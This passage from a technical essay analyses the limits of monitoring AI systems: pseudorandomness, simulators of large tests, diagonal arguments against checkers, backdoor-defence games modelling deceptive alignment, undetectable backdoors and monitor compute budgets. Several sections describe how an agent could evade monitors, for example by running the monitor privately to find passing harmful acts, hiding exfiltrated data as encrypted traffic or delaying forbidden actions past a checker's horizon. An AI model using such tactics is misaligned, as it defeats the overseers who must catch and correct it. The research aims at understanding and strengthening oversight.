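| No efficient forecaster always passes the factoring test | Factoring is hard |
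| One efficient generator defeats every polynomial-time predictor | One-way functions exist |
| Short descriptions can be useless to efficient bettors (Nandakumar and colleagues) | One-way functions exist |
| The best efficient model of a generator's output is close to fair coins (Fortnow) | One-way functions exist |
| Every efficient source has an extrapolator that works at infinitely many lengths | One-way functions don't exist |

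Whether one-way functions exist was still an open question in early December 2026. benwr (2026) notes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that there are basically no problems that anyone has proved to be easy to pose and hard to solve in the way cryptography needs. One-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but that no efficient method can find. A proof of P ≠ NP might not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because they have to be hard to invert on typical outputs and not only in the worst case. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that P versus NP was still open in late November, although OpenAI and Anthropic had just published proofs about an algebraic relative of it. They add that AI had not publicly broken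 any widely used modern encryption, but they quote Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI companies held unpublished results in cryptography.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that satisfying a long list of simple logical conditions takes exponential time in the worst case. Independent researchers were still examining the result when Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reported it. If the disproof holds, a hardness assumption that researchers relied on for decades will have failed. One-way functions could still exist, because inverting them only has to take longer than any polynomial, which can be far less than exponential time.

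Some candidates for one-way functions also face new attacks. Google DeepMind's AI agents found more efficient attacks on 1,024-bit keys for RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) found only rumours, and no evidence, of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed to withstand quantum computers, but that the algorithm poses no immediate threat.

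The theorems require only that some one-way function exists, so breaking one candidate wouldn't refute them, but it could make generators built from that candidate predictable. Liu and Pass note that Levin constructed a specific function that is one-way if any function is.

### Unpredictable bits and visible harm

A monitor can detect harm without being able to predict a program's bits. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's files in an order that depends on a pseudorandom generator. Even a simple monitor can detect that files are disappearing, though no efficient monitor can predict which file the agent will delete next.

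The generator could instead determine when the agent does harm, say on one action in 100. The best forecast an efficient monitor can make from past behaviour is then 1% for every action, which doesn't help it decide which actions to block in advance. A monitor that examines each proposed action before it takes effect might still catch every harmful one if the harm is easy to recognise, just as anyone can check a list of factors they could not have predicted.

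Unpredictability is more dangerous when the harm is also hard to recognise. If an agent encrypts stolen data before sending it out, the message may look exactly like legitimate encrypted traffic. A monitor could flag every encrypted message, which would cause many false alarms, or check which files the agent read before sending the message. In some cases, an attacker can plant harmful behaviour that no efficient check of the program will find.

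## Must a model be larger than the tests it passes?

A program that forecasts 50% for every pseudorandom bit passes every efficient test and uses far less computation than the tests do. But most targets have structure that a test can detect, and a model has to reproduce that structure to pass. For years, theorists had good reasons to think such a model must generally be larger than the tests.

Here a target is a function g that gives each n-bit input, such as a patient's file, a probability that the outcome is 1. A simulator h gives its own probabilities. A test takes one input with an outcome and either accepts or rejects. The simulator passes if the test's acceptance rates on real outcomes and on outcomes drawn from h differ by at most ε. Size is again the number of gates in a circuit.

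### Correcting a model until it passes

In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2008), Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved that for every target, size s and tolerance ε, some simulator of size O(s/ε²) passes all tests of size up to s. The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the target is. The result is called the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, after Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which shows that any large graph can be split into a few parts with almost randomly distributed edges between them.

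The proof builds the simulator in steps:

1. Start with a constant prediction, such as 50% for every input.
2. Look for a test of size at most s that the current predictions fail.
3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, shift the predictions by ε in the direction that test indicates, cut off anything below 0 or above 1, and return to step 2.

To find the direction, let f(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) for a test A. f(x) is 1 on inputs where only an outcome of 1 makes the test positive, −1 where only an outcome of 0 does, and 0 where the outcome makes no difference. The gap between the test's two positive rates is the average of f(x)(g(x) − h(x)) over all inputs. The correction adds εf(x) to h(x) if the gap is above ε and subtracts it if the gap is below −ε.

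Suppose half of all patients smoke, 30% of smokers survive, the tolerance ε is 0.05, and the simulator starts by giving everybody a 50% chance of survival. The test "Is this a smoker who survived?" is positive for 15% of real cases and 25% of simulated ones. Two corrections lower the prediction for smokers to 45% and then to 40%. The simulated rate is then 20%, within ε of the real rate, so the simulator passes this test even though its prediction for smokers is still ten points too high.

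The corrections can't go on for long, because each one reduces the average squared error, E[(g − h)²]. Before any cutting off, the reduction is

E[(g − h)²] − E[(g − h − εf)²] = 2ε·E[f(g − h)] − ε²·E[f²] > 2ε² − ε² = ε²

The inequality holds because the gap is above ε and |f| is at most 1. Cutting off impossible predictions brings them closer to the target. The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, so there are at most 1/ε² corrections. Trevisan and colleagues instead cut off the running total of all corrections, which requires a longer proof but gives the same bound.

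Each correction adds roughly one test to the circuit. For ε = 0.1, the simulator needs at most 100 corrections, so its size is on the order of 100 × s, where s is the limit on test size. For ε = 0.01, it needs at most 10,000 corrections, so its size is on the order of 10,000 × s. If s is a million gates, the simulator has about 100 million gates for ε = 0.1 and ten billion for ε = 0.01. Starting from a prediction of 50% cuts the maximum number of corrections by a factor of four, because the initial squared error is at most 1/4.

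Trevisan and colleagues also give a proof based on game theory, in which one player picks a small simulator and the other picks a test. A standard theorem about such games implies that either some mixture of small simulators passes every test, or a single mixture of tests detects every small simulator. The second case is impossible because a simulator can avoid detection by grouping inputs by the score that the mixture of tests gives them and predicting the average outcome in each group. This proof gives a larger simulator, of order s/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors.

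### What a simulator gets right

A simulator can pass every test without being close to the target. For example, a constant prediction of 50% passes when g is a random function. The lemma guarantees that the tests cannot distinguish the inputs on which h is too high from those on which it is too low.

Still, Trevisan and colleagues prove that when g is always 0 or 1, any function as small as the tests has an average error at least about half the simulator's. If the simulator h is off by 30 percentage points on average, any function that small must be off by nearly 15.

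They also use the simulator to prove a theorem of Impagliazzo's about where small circuits fail. Suppose every circuit somewhat larger than s gets at least 10% of inputs wrong, possibly a different 10% for each circuit. The theorem gives a single weighting of the inputs, spread over at least a tenth of them, on which no circuit of size s is right much more than half the time. They weight each input by the simulator's error on it. Combining small circuits helps little on these inputs unless the combination is larger than s.

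With slightly more computation, a simulator can also be approximately calibrated. For example, about 70% of the cases it assigns a probability of 70% turn out to be 1s. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* gives a calibrated version that still uses only order 1/ε² tests, plus some extra gates whose number doesn't depend on the size of the tests. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) uses this kind of calibration to show that a single function can capture both how hard a source is to predict and how random it looks.

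### Arguments that the simulator must be larger

A simulator can't always be much smaller than the tests it passes, though a small one would be much better. Trevisan and colleagues show this with two counterexamples.

One argument uses hash functions. For a given circuit size s, it takes a family of functions in which any t values of a randomly chosen member are independent, where t is of order s log s. A random member is so unlikely to agree with any given circuit of size s on more than 55% of inputs that these probabilities, added up over all such circuits, total less than one. So some member g agrees with no circuit of size s on more than 55% of inputs.

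A circuit of size about n·s, ignoring logarithmic factors, can compute this g, so it can serve as a test that checks whether the outcome equals g(x). Every real case passes this test, but at most about 55% of the cases from any simulator of size s do. With 100-bit inputs and simulators of a million gates, a test of about 100 million gates is enough to distinguish every such simulator from the real cases.

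The other counterexample concerns programs that generate whole strings. An extractor is a function that turns a string from any sufficiently random source into a nearly fair bit, provided that a circuit of limited size generates the string. The source to be simulated picks uniformly among all strings on which the extractor outputs 1. It is highly random, since about half of all strings qualify. If a small simulator of this source is also random enough, the extractor outputs 1 on the simulator's strings only about half the time. The extractor, which is only polynomially larger than the simulator, therefore distinguishes the simulator from the source.

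A later lower bound comes from cryptography, where a simulator may have to imitate a few leaked bits about a secret. Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, construct a simulator about 2^ℓ/ε² times as complex as the tests when ℓ bits leak, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no simulator can be much simpler if it uses the tests only as black boxes and meets one other mild restriction. For a single bit, the factor is of order 1/ε², as in the regularity lemma. The lower bound seems to rule out even a simulator the same size as its tests.

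### Supersimulators

None of these arguments excludes a different kind of guarantee. Dwork and Tankala noticed that the counterexamples choose the target after fixing the size of the simulator. If the target comes first and the size can depend on it, small simulators can pass much larger tests. They call such simulators supersimulators. Their later paper, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, which supersedes the first, states the result as follows. For every function g with values 0 and 1, every k and every ε, there is a size s between n and

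n^(k^O(1/ε²))

and a simulator of size at most s that passes every test of size up to s^k. With k = 2, a simulator of a million gates would pass tests of a trillion gates.

The order of the choices is what makes this compatible with the counterexamples:

- In the regularity lemma, you choose any size s and any target, and a simulator exists that is larger than the tests.
- In the counterexamples, you choose a size, and then there is a target that defeats every simulator of that size.
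- In the supersimulator theorem, you choose a target, and then there is at least one size at which a simulator passes much larger tests.

The hash function above defeats all simulators of a million gates. But a simulator of about 100 million gates, ignoring logarithmic factors, can compute it exactly and pass every test, whatever the test's size. Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven depended on the same order of choices.

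The black-box lower bound doesn't apply either, because it requires a particular structure. It is also a bound on how many times the simulator uses a test, not on how large the tests are. A simulator can be smaller than the largest test it passes if it is built from much smaller tests.

A test larger than the simulator can contain a copy of it and compute every prediction in advance. In the diagonal argument, that defeated any predictor, because the sequence could contradict each prediction. Here the outcomes come from a target that doesn't depend on the simulator, so the test can't use the predictions to change the outcomes.

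### How the size grows

The construction is the same as for the regularity lemma, except that the tests get larger after every correction. The table shows this for 100-bit inputs with k = 2 and ε = 0.25, starting from a prediction of 50% and ignoring constant factors.

| Corrections so far | Size of simulator | Size of tests it must pass | Squared error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
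| 1 | 10,000 | 10⁸ | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 0.125 |
| 3 | 10¹⁶ | 10³² | 0.0625 |

At each stage, either the simulator passes all tests of the size shown and the construction stops, or it fails some test, which becomes part of the next simulator. After three corrections, it cannot fail another test, because a fourth correction would have to reduce the squared error by more than the amount left. At least one row must therefore give a supersimulator, but which row depends on the target. For a random function, it is almost certainly the first, since a constant prediction of 50% already passes all tests of 10,000 gates.

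Smaller tolerances allow more corrections, and each correction raises the size to the k-th power. In the paper's example, with k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the range of sizes runs from n to n^(10³⁰⁰). A more careful count, starting from 50%, gives at most 24 corrections and lowers the exponent to about 10⁴⁸.

These upper ends are so large that the theorem is trivial for realistic inputs. A circuit with about 2ⁿ gates can store the right answer for every n-bit input and so pass every test. With an exponent of 10³⁰⁰, that lookup table falls within the allowed range unless the inputs are longer than about 10³⁰³ bits. The example in the table is more informative, since 10¹⁶ gates are far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ that a lookup table needs for 100-bit inputs. But it lets a test's positive rates differ by up to 25 percentage points.

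The range is also much smaller if the tests need to be larger than the simulator by only a fixed factor. If they are ten times as large, each correction multiplies the simulator's size by about ten. With ε = 0.25, three corrections increase it about a thousandfold. With ε = 0.1, 24 corrections could still increase it by a factor of about 10²⁴.

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* applies this milder version to a problem where an observer gets several samples from one of two known sources and must say which. The paper replaces the sources with stand-ins for which statistics alone determines how well an observer with limited computation can do. Supersimulators need only one size limit, while ordinary simulators need a different one for each direction of the comparison.

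The paper also constructs two models that are close to each other on average. The larger one passes tests far more complex than the smaller model itself, and as the models grow, its error can be made to shrink as fast as the designer likes. The smaller model then passes those tests too, but with an error that depends on how close the two models are.

### Tests that can question the model

The idea behind supersimulators was already implicit in Dwork and colleagues' work on outcome indistinguishability. They distinguish four levels of access for the medical board that audits survival forecasts, and these levels require predictors of very different sizes. In the table, s is the size of the tests and n is the length of a patient's file.

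| Level | What the board can use | Size of predictor that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The patient's file and an outcome | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for that patient | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle access | Also predictions for up to q files of its choice | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | The program's full code | n^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

The figure for code access assumes that the tests' size is at most a fixed power of n plus the length of the code. For sample access, Dwork and Tankala note that some common versions of the requirement need a higher power of 1/ε, such as the fourth.

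Without access to the predictions, the board can check only whether average outcomes are right in every group of patients that its tests can identify. Suppose all patients have a 50% chance of survival, but the program gives 90% to half of them and 10% to the rest, split by a rule too complicated for the tests. Each of those groups then seems to have the right average. A board that sees the predictions will notice that only half of the patients given 90% survive.

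With oracle access, the board can also change one entry in a file and see how the prediction changes. With code access, it can run the program itself as often as its time allows, so it can do everything the other levels permit.

In the constructions at the upper levels, a test needs the finished predictor, which is itself built from tests. Dwork and colleagues avoid this circularity by having each test query the current version of the predictor. If a test succeeds, they build copies of that version into the test, and build the test into the next version. If each test makes q queries, each round multiplies the predictor's size by roughly q, which is why 1/ε² appears in the exponent.

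Some of this growth is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues prove a lower bound by assuming that counting cliques of k points in a network of d points takes about d^(αk) steps, for some constant α above zero. A clique is a group of points that are all connected to each other. Under this assumption, there is a target for which any predictor that takes much fewer than d^(αk) steps fails some test that takes about d³ steps and makes about d queries. The tolerance is 1/(100k), so halving it doubles the exponent αk.

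The proof uses a chain of functions, each harder to compute than the one before and each determining the outcomes for a different part of the inputs. A fast test can't compute a hard function alone, but it can break the problem into several easier problems from the previous step of the chain and use the predictor's answers to those. If the predictor has passed the earlier tests, its answers are mostly right, and the functions are chosen so that a test can work around occasional errors. To pass all the tests, the predictor must therefore compute the hardest function in the chain, even though each test needs little computation.

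The same reasoning applies to supersimulators, because a test larger than the simulator can contain enough copies of it to answer all these questions. If the clique assumption also holds for circuits, the exponent at the upper end of their range must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. There is still a huge gap between this bound and the known constructions.

Dwork and colleagues also have a result that needs a much weaker assumption, that polynomial time with random coin tosses isn't enough to solve every problem in PSPACE. Under this assumption, there is a target for which every polynomial-time predictor fails at least one polynomial-time test with oracle access. However, the tolerance has to shrink as the inputs get longer, and generating the target's outcomes may take exponential time.

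These results give auditors a reason to ask for more than a record of past predictions. Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors should at least be able to query the program, because they can then run much stronger tests with the same amount of computation.

### Limits for an overseer

An overseer might use a simulator to forecast when an AI system will do something harmful. The supersimulator theorem suggests that the simulator could pass tests run by auditors who use much more computation than it does. But the theorem only shows that such a simulator exists. Step 2 of the construction requires someone to find a test that succeeds, and a simple search through all circuits is infeasible even for circuits of 100 gates. The overseer also can't tell from the theorem which size will work.

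Dwork and Tankala cite a result on neural networks that comes closest to a training method. A network with the lowest possible squared error for its size meets the standard for sample access, except at a limited number of sizes. This is because accuracy can't make many large jumps as models grow, which is similar to the reasoning behind supersimulators. In practice, training isn't guaranteed to find such a network.

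A constant tolerance works poorly when harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a model that always predicts 0% passes every test at ε = 0.1, and even at ε = 0.001. A useful tolerance would have to be smaller, such as 0.0005. At that tolerance, the regularity lemma needs at most 4,000 corrections, because the squared error is at most 0.001 when starting from 0%, and the simulator is about 4,000 times as large as the tests. But a supersimulator that passes tests of size s² might need an exponent of 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ in its size.

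A model that passes every test may still be unable to identify the harmful actions, for example when a pseudorandom generator determines their timing. Dwork and colleagues similarly conclude that, in science, it is possible to learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection can expose.

The theorem can also help the system that an overseer is trying to check. Suppose a model imitates a trusted model's yes-or-no answers. At some sizes, the imitator could pass tests that use far more computation than it does, even if many of its answers differ from the trusted model's. This applies to tests that examine one random case at a time. An overseer that can compare the two models' answers to the same question could still notice the differences.

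Seeing several random cases helps a checker only to a limited extent. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* uses supersimulators to prove that if a small circuit can reliably decide whether a function has some property from m random inputs and the function's answers to them, the property is nearly equivalent to one that depends only on the function's average answer in each of several groups of inputs. A circuit of moderate size can sort inputs into those groups. If a system gives harmful answers, such a checker can measure how common they are in each group, but it can't detect a rule about which inputs within a group trigger them. This restriction is strong only if m is small, because the number of groups can grow doubly exponentially with m.

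All these theorems also assume that the inputs come from a fixed distribution and that the target stays the same while someone builds the simulator. A deceptive system that can observe its monitor may change its behaviour in response. Each change creates a new target, and a simulator large enough for the old target may be too small for the new one.

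## What does the asymmetry imply for monitors and anomaly detectors?

Diagonalisation applies to monitors almost unchanged. A fixed, deterministic monitor can't be right about every strategy in a class that has enough computation to work out the monitor's verdicts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a version of this for an AI agent that writes programs and a checker that reads each one before it runs. The checker has to decide whether the program would take a forbidden action, such as deleting a backup, within its first T steps.

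The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes the backup if the checker approves, and otherwise does nothing. If the verdict comes early enough for the program to act on it within T steps, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take T steps on this program, up to a constant factor. Running the program in a sandbox for T steps would give the same answer.

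Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the time, were always wrong. Memory has a similar limit. A checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs more memory than m bits minus an amount that depends on the length of its code.

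These results are limited because one of the two errors does no damage. A checker that rejects the self-referential program raises a false alarm, but the backup is still there. For the argument to show that a monitor misses real harm, three conditions must hold: the strategy can imitate the monitor, some of the acts the monitor passes are harmful, and the monitor has to keep false alarms low.

### What happens when a premise fails

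An agent that can run the monitor can test harmful acts in private and carry out the first one that passes. If the monitor passes one harmful act in 1,000, this takes about 1,000 runs on average. An agent limited to ten runs finds such an act about 1% of the time. Keeping the monitor's code or its random choices secret also makes the search harder. Neither limiting runs nor secrecy helps against an agent that already tends, by luck or through training, to choose harmful acts that the monitor passes.

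A monitor with more compute than the agent doesn't always win. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers who submit a batch of inputs for a defender to classify. An attack succeeds if the defender gets many of them wrong and can't tell the batch from ordinary inputs. For every learnable classification task, ignoring constant factors, some attacker of size S beats every defender much smaller than √S, or some defender of size S withstands every attacker much smaller than √S, or both. If S is a trillion gates, √S is a million. So a large advantage in compute guarantees success for at least one side, but which side depends on the task.

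Gluch and colleagues also show that the timing of a defender's computation can matter. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are tasks with many valid answers on which no fixed model within a given training budget is safe, but a defender that computes more after seeing the input is safe.

The second premise fails if the monitor can recognise every harmful act as it happens. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that such a monitor can be perfect, provided it observes every action and can stop each one in time. For example, a monitor can block every command to delete a backup without making mistakes, although no checker could always predict from a program's text whether the program would issue one. The difficulty returns when the harm lies in the content of a message or file. If the agent sends a program for another machine to run, the monitor must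 again predict what that program would do.

Without the third premise, a monitor could catch everything unsafe by blocking everything. Less drastically, it could approve only what it can prove safe. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that extend its core. To see how many safe machines such caution can block, Pérez-Acle listed all machines of a simple type with three to five internal states and approved only those with no forbidden instruction. This rule never approved an unsafe machine. It approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

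If outputs come from a fixed distribution, a guard's average error can in principle be as low as anyone likes. Suppose a finite list of outputs covers 99% of ordinary use. A guard that passes the harmless outputs on the list and blocks everything else lets no harmful output through and raises false alarms less than 1% of the time. Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that their impossibility theorems put no lower limit on average error. But somebody has to judge every output on the list correctly, and for free text the list would be impossibly long.

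### When one miss is too many

Low regret is a poor goal for a monitor if a single miss can do irreparable harm. Hedge's bound allows up to 186 extra mistakes in 10,000 items, which may be acceptable for filtering spam but not for detecting thefts of a model's weights. The auction and logical induction offer even less protection, since their guarantees allow any finite number of early failures.

A shrinking average risk doesn't help much either. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. Over a million rounds, the average is about 0.0013% per round, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the chance of getting through T rounds safely is

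1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

so after a million rounds it is about one in a million.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore sets a stricter goal for a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. The learner's total risk of catastrophe, beyond the mentor's own, has to shrink to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that this is possible, even though the total never falls from one round to the next, because the goal compares runs of different planned lengths. A learner set up for a million rounds has to be more careful from the start than one set up for a thousand.

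Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, if a learner asks the mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds, catastrophe is almost certain in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. They also give an algorithm for which both the excess risk and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help shrink to zero. The algorithm requires that the mentor's policy come from a class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, and that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation be almost as safe in similar ones.

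For a monitor, the mentor could be a human reviewer or a model that takes much more compute to run. The assumption about similar situations is the weak point, because an attacker can design a harmful input to look almost exactly like a harmless one. The algorithm could still work if the monitor measured similarity by something that separates the two, such as the monitored model's internal activity, but such a measure may not be available.

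### The backdoor-defence game

An anomaly detector doesn't need a definition of harm. It only has to notice that a model is behaving differently from usual, or for different reasons. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* turns a simple version of this task into a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class. The function's outputs are 0 or 1.
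2. Chance picks an input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger.

The defender receives the full description of the function, the input, and the function's outputs on as many random inputs as it has time to examine, but it never receives the other function for comparison. It wins by accepting the original or rejecting the backdoored function, so guessing wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with 99% confidence if some defense strategy wins at least 99% of the time against every attacker.

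The game comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC uses it as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can be uncooperative later. The original function stands for a cooperative model, the backdoored function for a deceptive one, and the trigger for a situation in which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

Defence is possible only because the game draws the trigger at random after the attacker has committed to the original function. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who could choose the trigger could pick an input at random, use the function that outputs 1 there as the original, and use a function that outputs 1 at some other random input as the backdoored one. Whether given the original or the backdoored function, the defender would almost always see a function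 whose single 1 is in a random place, and an unrelated random input. No amount of computation would help the defender tell the two cases apart, because the backdoor replaces the original function's unusual 1 at the trigger with the usual 0.

A deceptive model's trigger need not be random. The model may decide when to stop cooperating by reasoning about whether anyone is watching. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats the random trigger as a stand-in for a more realistic limit on the attacker, and suggests alternatives such as giving the attacker less compute or requiring it to show the defender its computation.

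*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies how to remove a backdoor without detecting it when the attacker can choose the input but not the distribution. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and an attacker asks for a sum x + y that it gets wrong. The defender picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three calculations are right at least 55% of the time, so the most common answer over many values of u is almost certainly correct. This works because addition has a known structure. The paper's theorems similarly assume that the true answers nearly follow a simple type of function, which is probably not the case for judgements about whether an action is harmful.

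### How much the defender has to compute

If the defender has unlimited computation, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, ARC puts it close to the number of parameters. The defender can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, so rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game.

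A function with a very rare exception is unusual for its class, and a newly trained copy is unlikely to reproduce the exception. Suppose the VC dimension is a billion and the backdoor changes the output on at most one in a trillion random inputs (ε). The defender trains a new function on the given function's outputs for 200 billion random inputs. The chance that the backdoor changed any of those outputs is at most 20%. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs, takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input being checked, and rejects that input if the vote disagrees with the given function. By the paper's bounds, the defender wins at least 98% of the time.

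If ε is one in a billion instead, the attacker can use a billion inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible, choose a random pattern, and change only the output for the trigger. The changed pattern looks as random as the original, so the defender can't tell whether it was changed.

ARC doubts that the method would transfer to deceptive alignment, although the threshold might seem to help overseers, since training would probably have corrected a model that misbehaved more often. The method relies on the retrained copies missing the trigger by chance, and a newly trained model might develop the same deception. It also needs a huge amount of computation to judge a single input, and the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time.

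A polynomial-time defender can use the same method whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples. Efficient learnability therefore implies efficient defendability. The converse is false, at least if programs can consult a shared table of random bits. In the paper's counterexample, each function is random except that it may have one special case written into its description. No efficient algorithm can learn random functions, but a defender can read the description to check whether its input is the special case.

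Small decision trees are a more natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input's bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender follows the input down the tree and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep.

Suppose, for example, that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf more than 20 questions deep. Each such leaf receives less than one input in a million, so false alarms occur on at most about 0.1% of random inputs. If the trigger reached a leaf no deeper than 20 in both trees, the trees would also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. That is at least one input in 2⁴⁰, or roughly a trillion. If ε is less than 2⁻⁴⁰, at least one of the two leaves must therefore be deeper than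 20, and it is almost always the one in the backdoored tree.

This defence is a small anomaly detector based on how the function reached its output, and it takes one run of the tree, with no training and no other inputs. Similar methods may be harder to find for other classes of functions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* describes a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a defender looking for rare combinations at single gates would find none. The defender might have to rewrite the formula before looking.

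For circuits of any polynomial size, no efficient defence exists if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist, and the second is that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. The attacker can then change a circuit's output only on the trigger, and a polynomial-time defender given the full circuit and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the circuit was changed.

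### Newer results on backdoors

Defenders have an advantage when they can examine a particular input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show that for a large class of deep networks, whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor that inspectors who see only the weights can hardly do better than guess at, however much computing power they have. The theorem doesn't cover inspectors who also see the inputs as they arrive.

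Limiting how the attacker can influence the model can help even more. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can act only through the labels of training examples. If training on those labels gives a model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training process. And if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, this kind of attack can't install it.

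Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance level when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem doesn't cover attackers who write a rule directly into the weights, and it assumes the defender has examples labelled as triggers or harmless inputs. It probably doesn't cover deceptive alignment either, since the training data wouldn't have labels for the situations in which the model stops cooperating.

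### Worst cases and typical cases

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that no input filter much faster than the model it protects can work in every case. They grant that the model in their proof may be contrived. Like the theorem on circuits, their result shows that a bad case exists, but not that training would produce one.

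Unsafe programs that pass a checker's test can be rare when nobody designed them to pass. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested each by running it for a limited number of steps. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, 30.2% passed an eight-step test, but only 2.9% passed a 16-step test. No unsafe program of any length passed a test of 128 steps or more. Unsafe random programs usually do something forbidden early in the run, whereas the programs written against a particular checker delayed it just long enough to pass.

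A monitor's low error rate on ordinary cases is weak evidence that losses to an attacker will be small. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, who gets past the monitor half the time and then does $100 million of damage. A bound given by Amer and colleagues puts the expected loss at $5,000 or more per use, however accurate the monitor is on everything else. A monitor can still be useful when a theorem rules out a perfect one. Antivirus software catches many viruses, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus, a result whose proof Amer and colleagues credit to Cohen.

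Trained AI systems lie somewhere between random programs and deliberate attacks. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the scrambled circuits in the proof, but notes that most trained networks are already hard for people to understand. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags it, training also favours any behaviour the monitor doesn't flag, including harmful behaviour. Random programs are then a poor guide to how often the monitor will fail.

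Developers can observe the whole training process, an advantage the defender in the game lacks. In the proof about circuits, the attacker uses a secret key to build the backdoored function, and a defender who had that key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC suggests that records of how a model was trained might similarly make deception detectable with a feasible amount of computation, even when the finished model is impossible to read.

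## How much compute do real overseers need?

Developers who deploy a monitor limit the compute it can use to check each action, usually to far less than the model uses to produce the action, and then measure how much harm gets through. They don't expect the monitor to be right about every strategy in a class.

### A budget for each action

The overhead of a check is the share of actions it covers times the ratio of the compute it uses per action it checks to the compute the model uses per action. The total overhead of several checks is the sum of their overheads.

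| Arrangement | Calculation | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor at a tenth of the model's cost, on every action | 1 × 0.1 | 10% |
| Twenty such monitors | 20 × 0.1 | 200% |
| A screen at 1% of the model's cost on every action, plus a check costing five times as much as the model on 2% of actions | 0.01 + 0.02 × 5 | 11% |

An overhead of 100% means the overseer uses as much compute as the model it watches, which corresponds to an overhead factor of 1 in the theorems. Twenty small monitors use twice as much compute as the model. At the same compute per monitor, an ensemble of 1,000, the size used to illustrate Hedge's regret bound, would use 100 times as much as the model.

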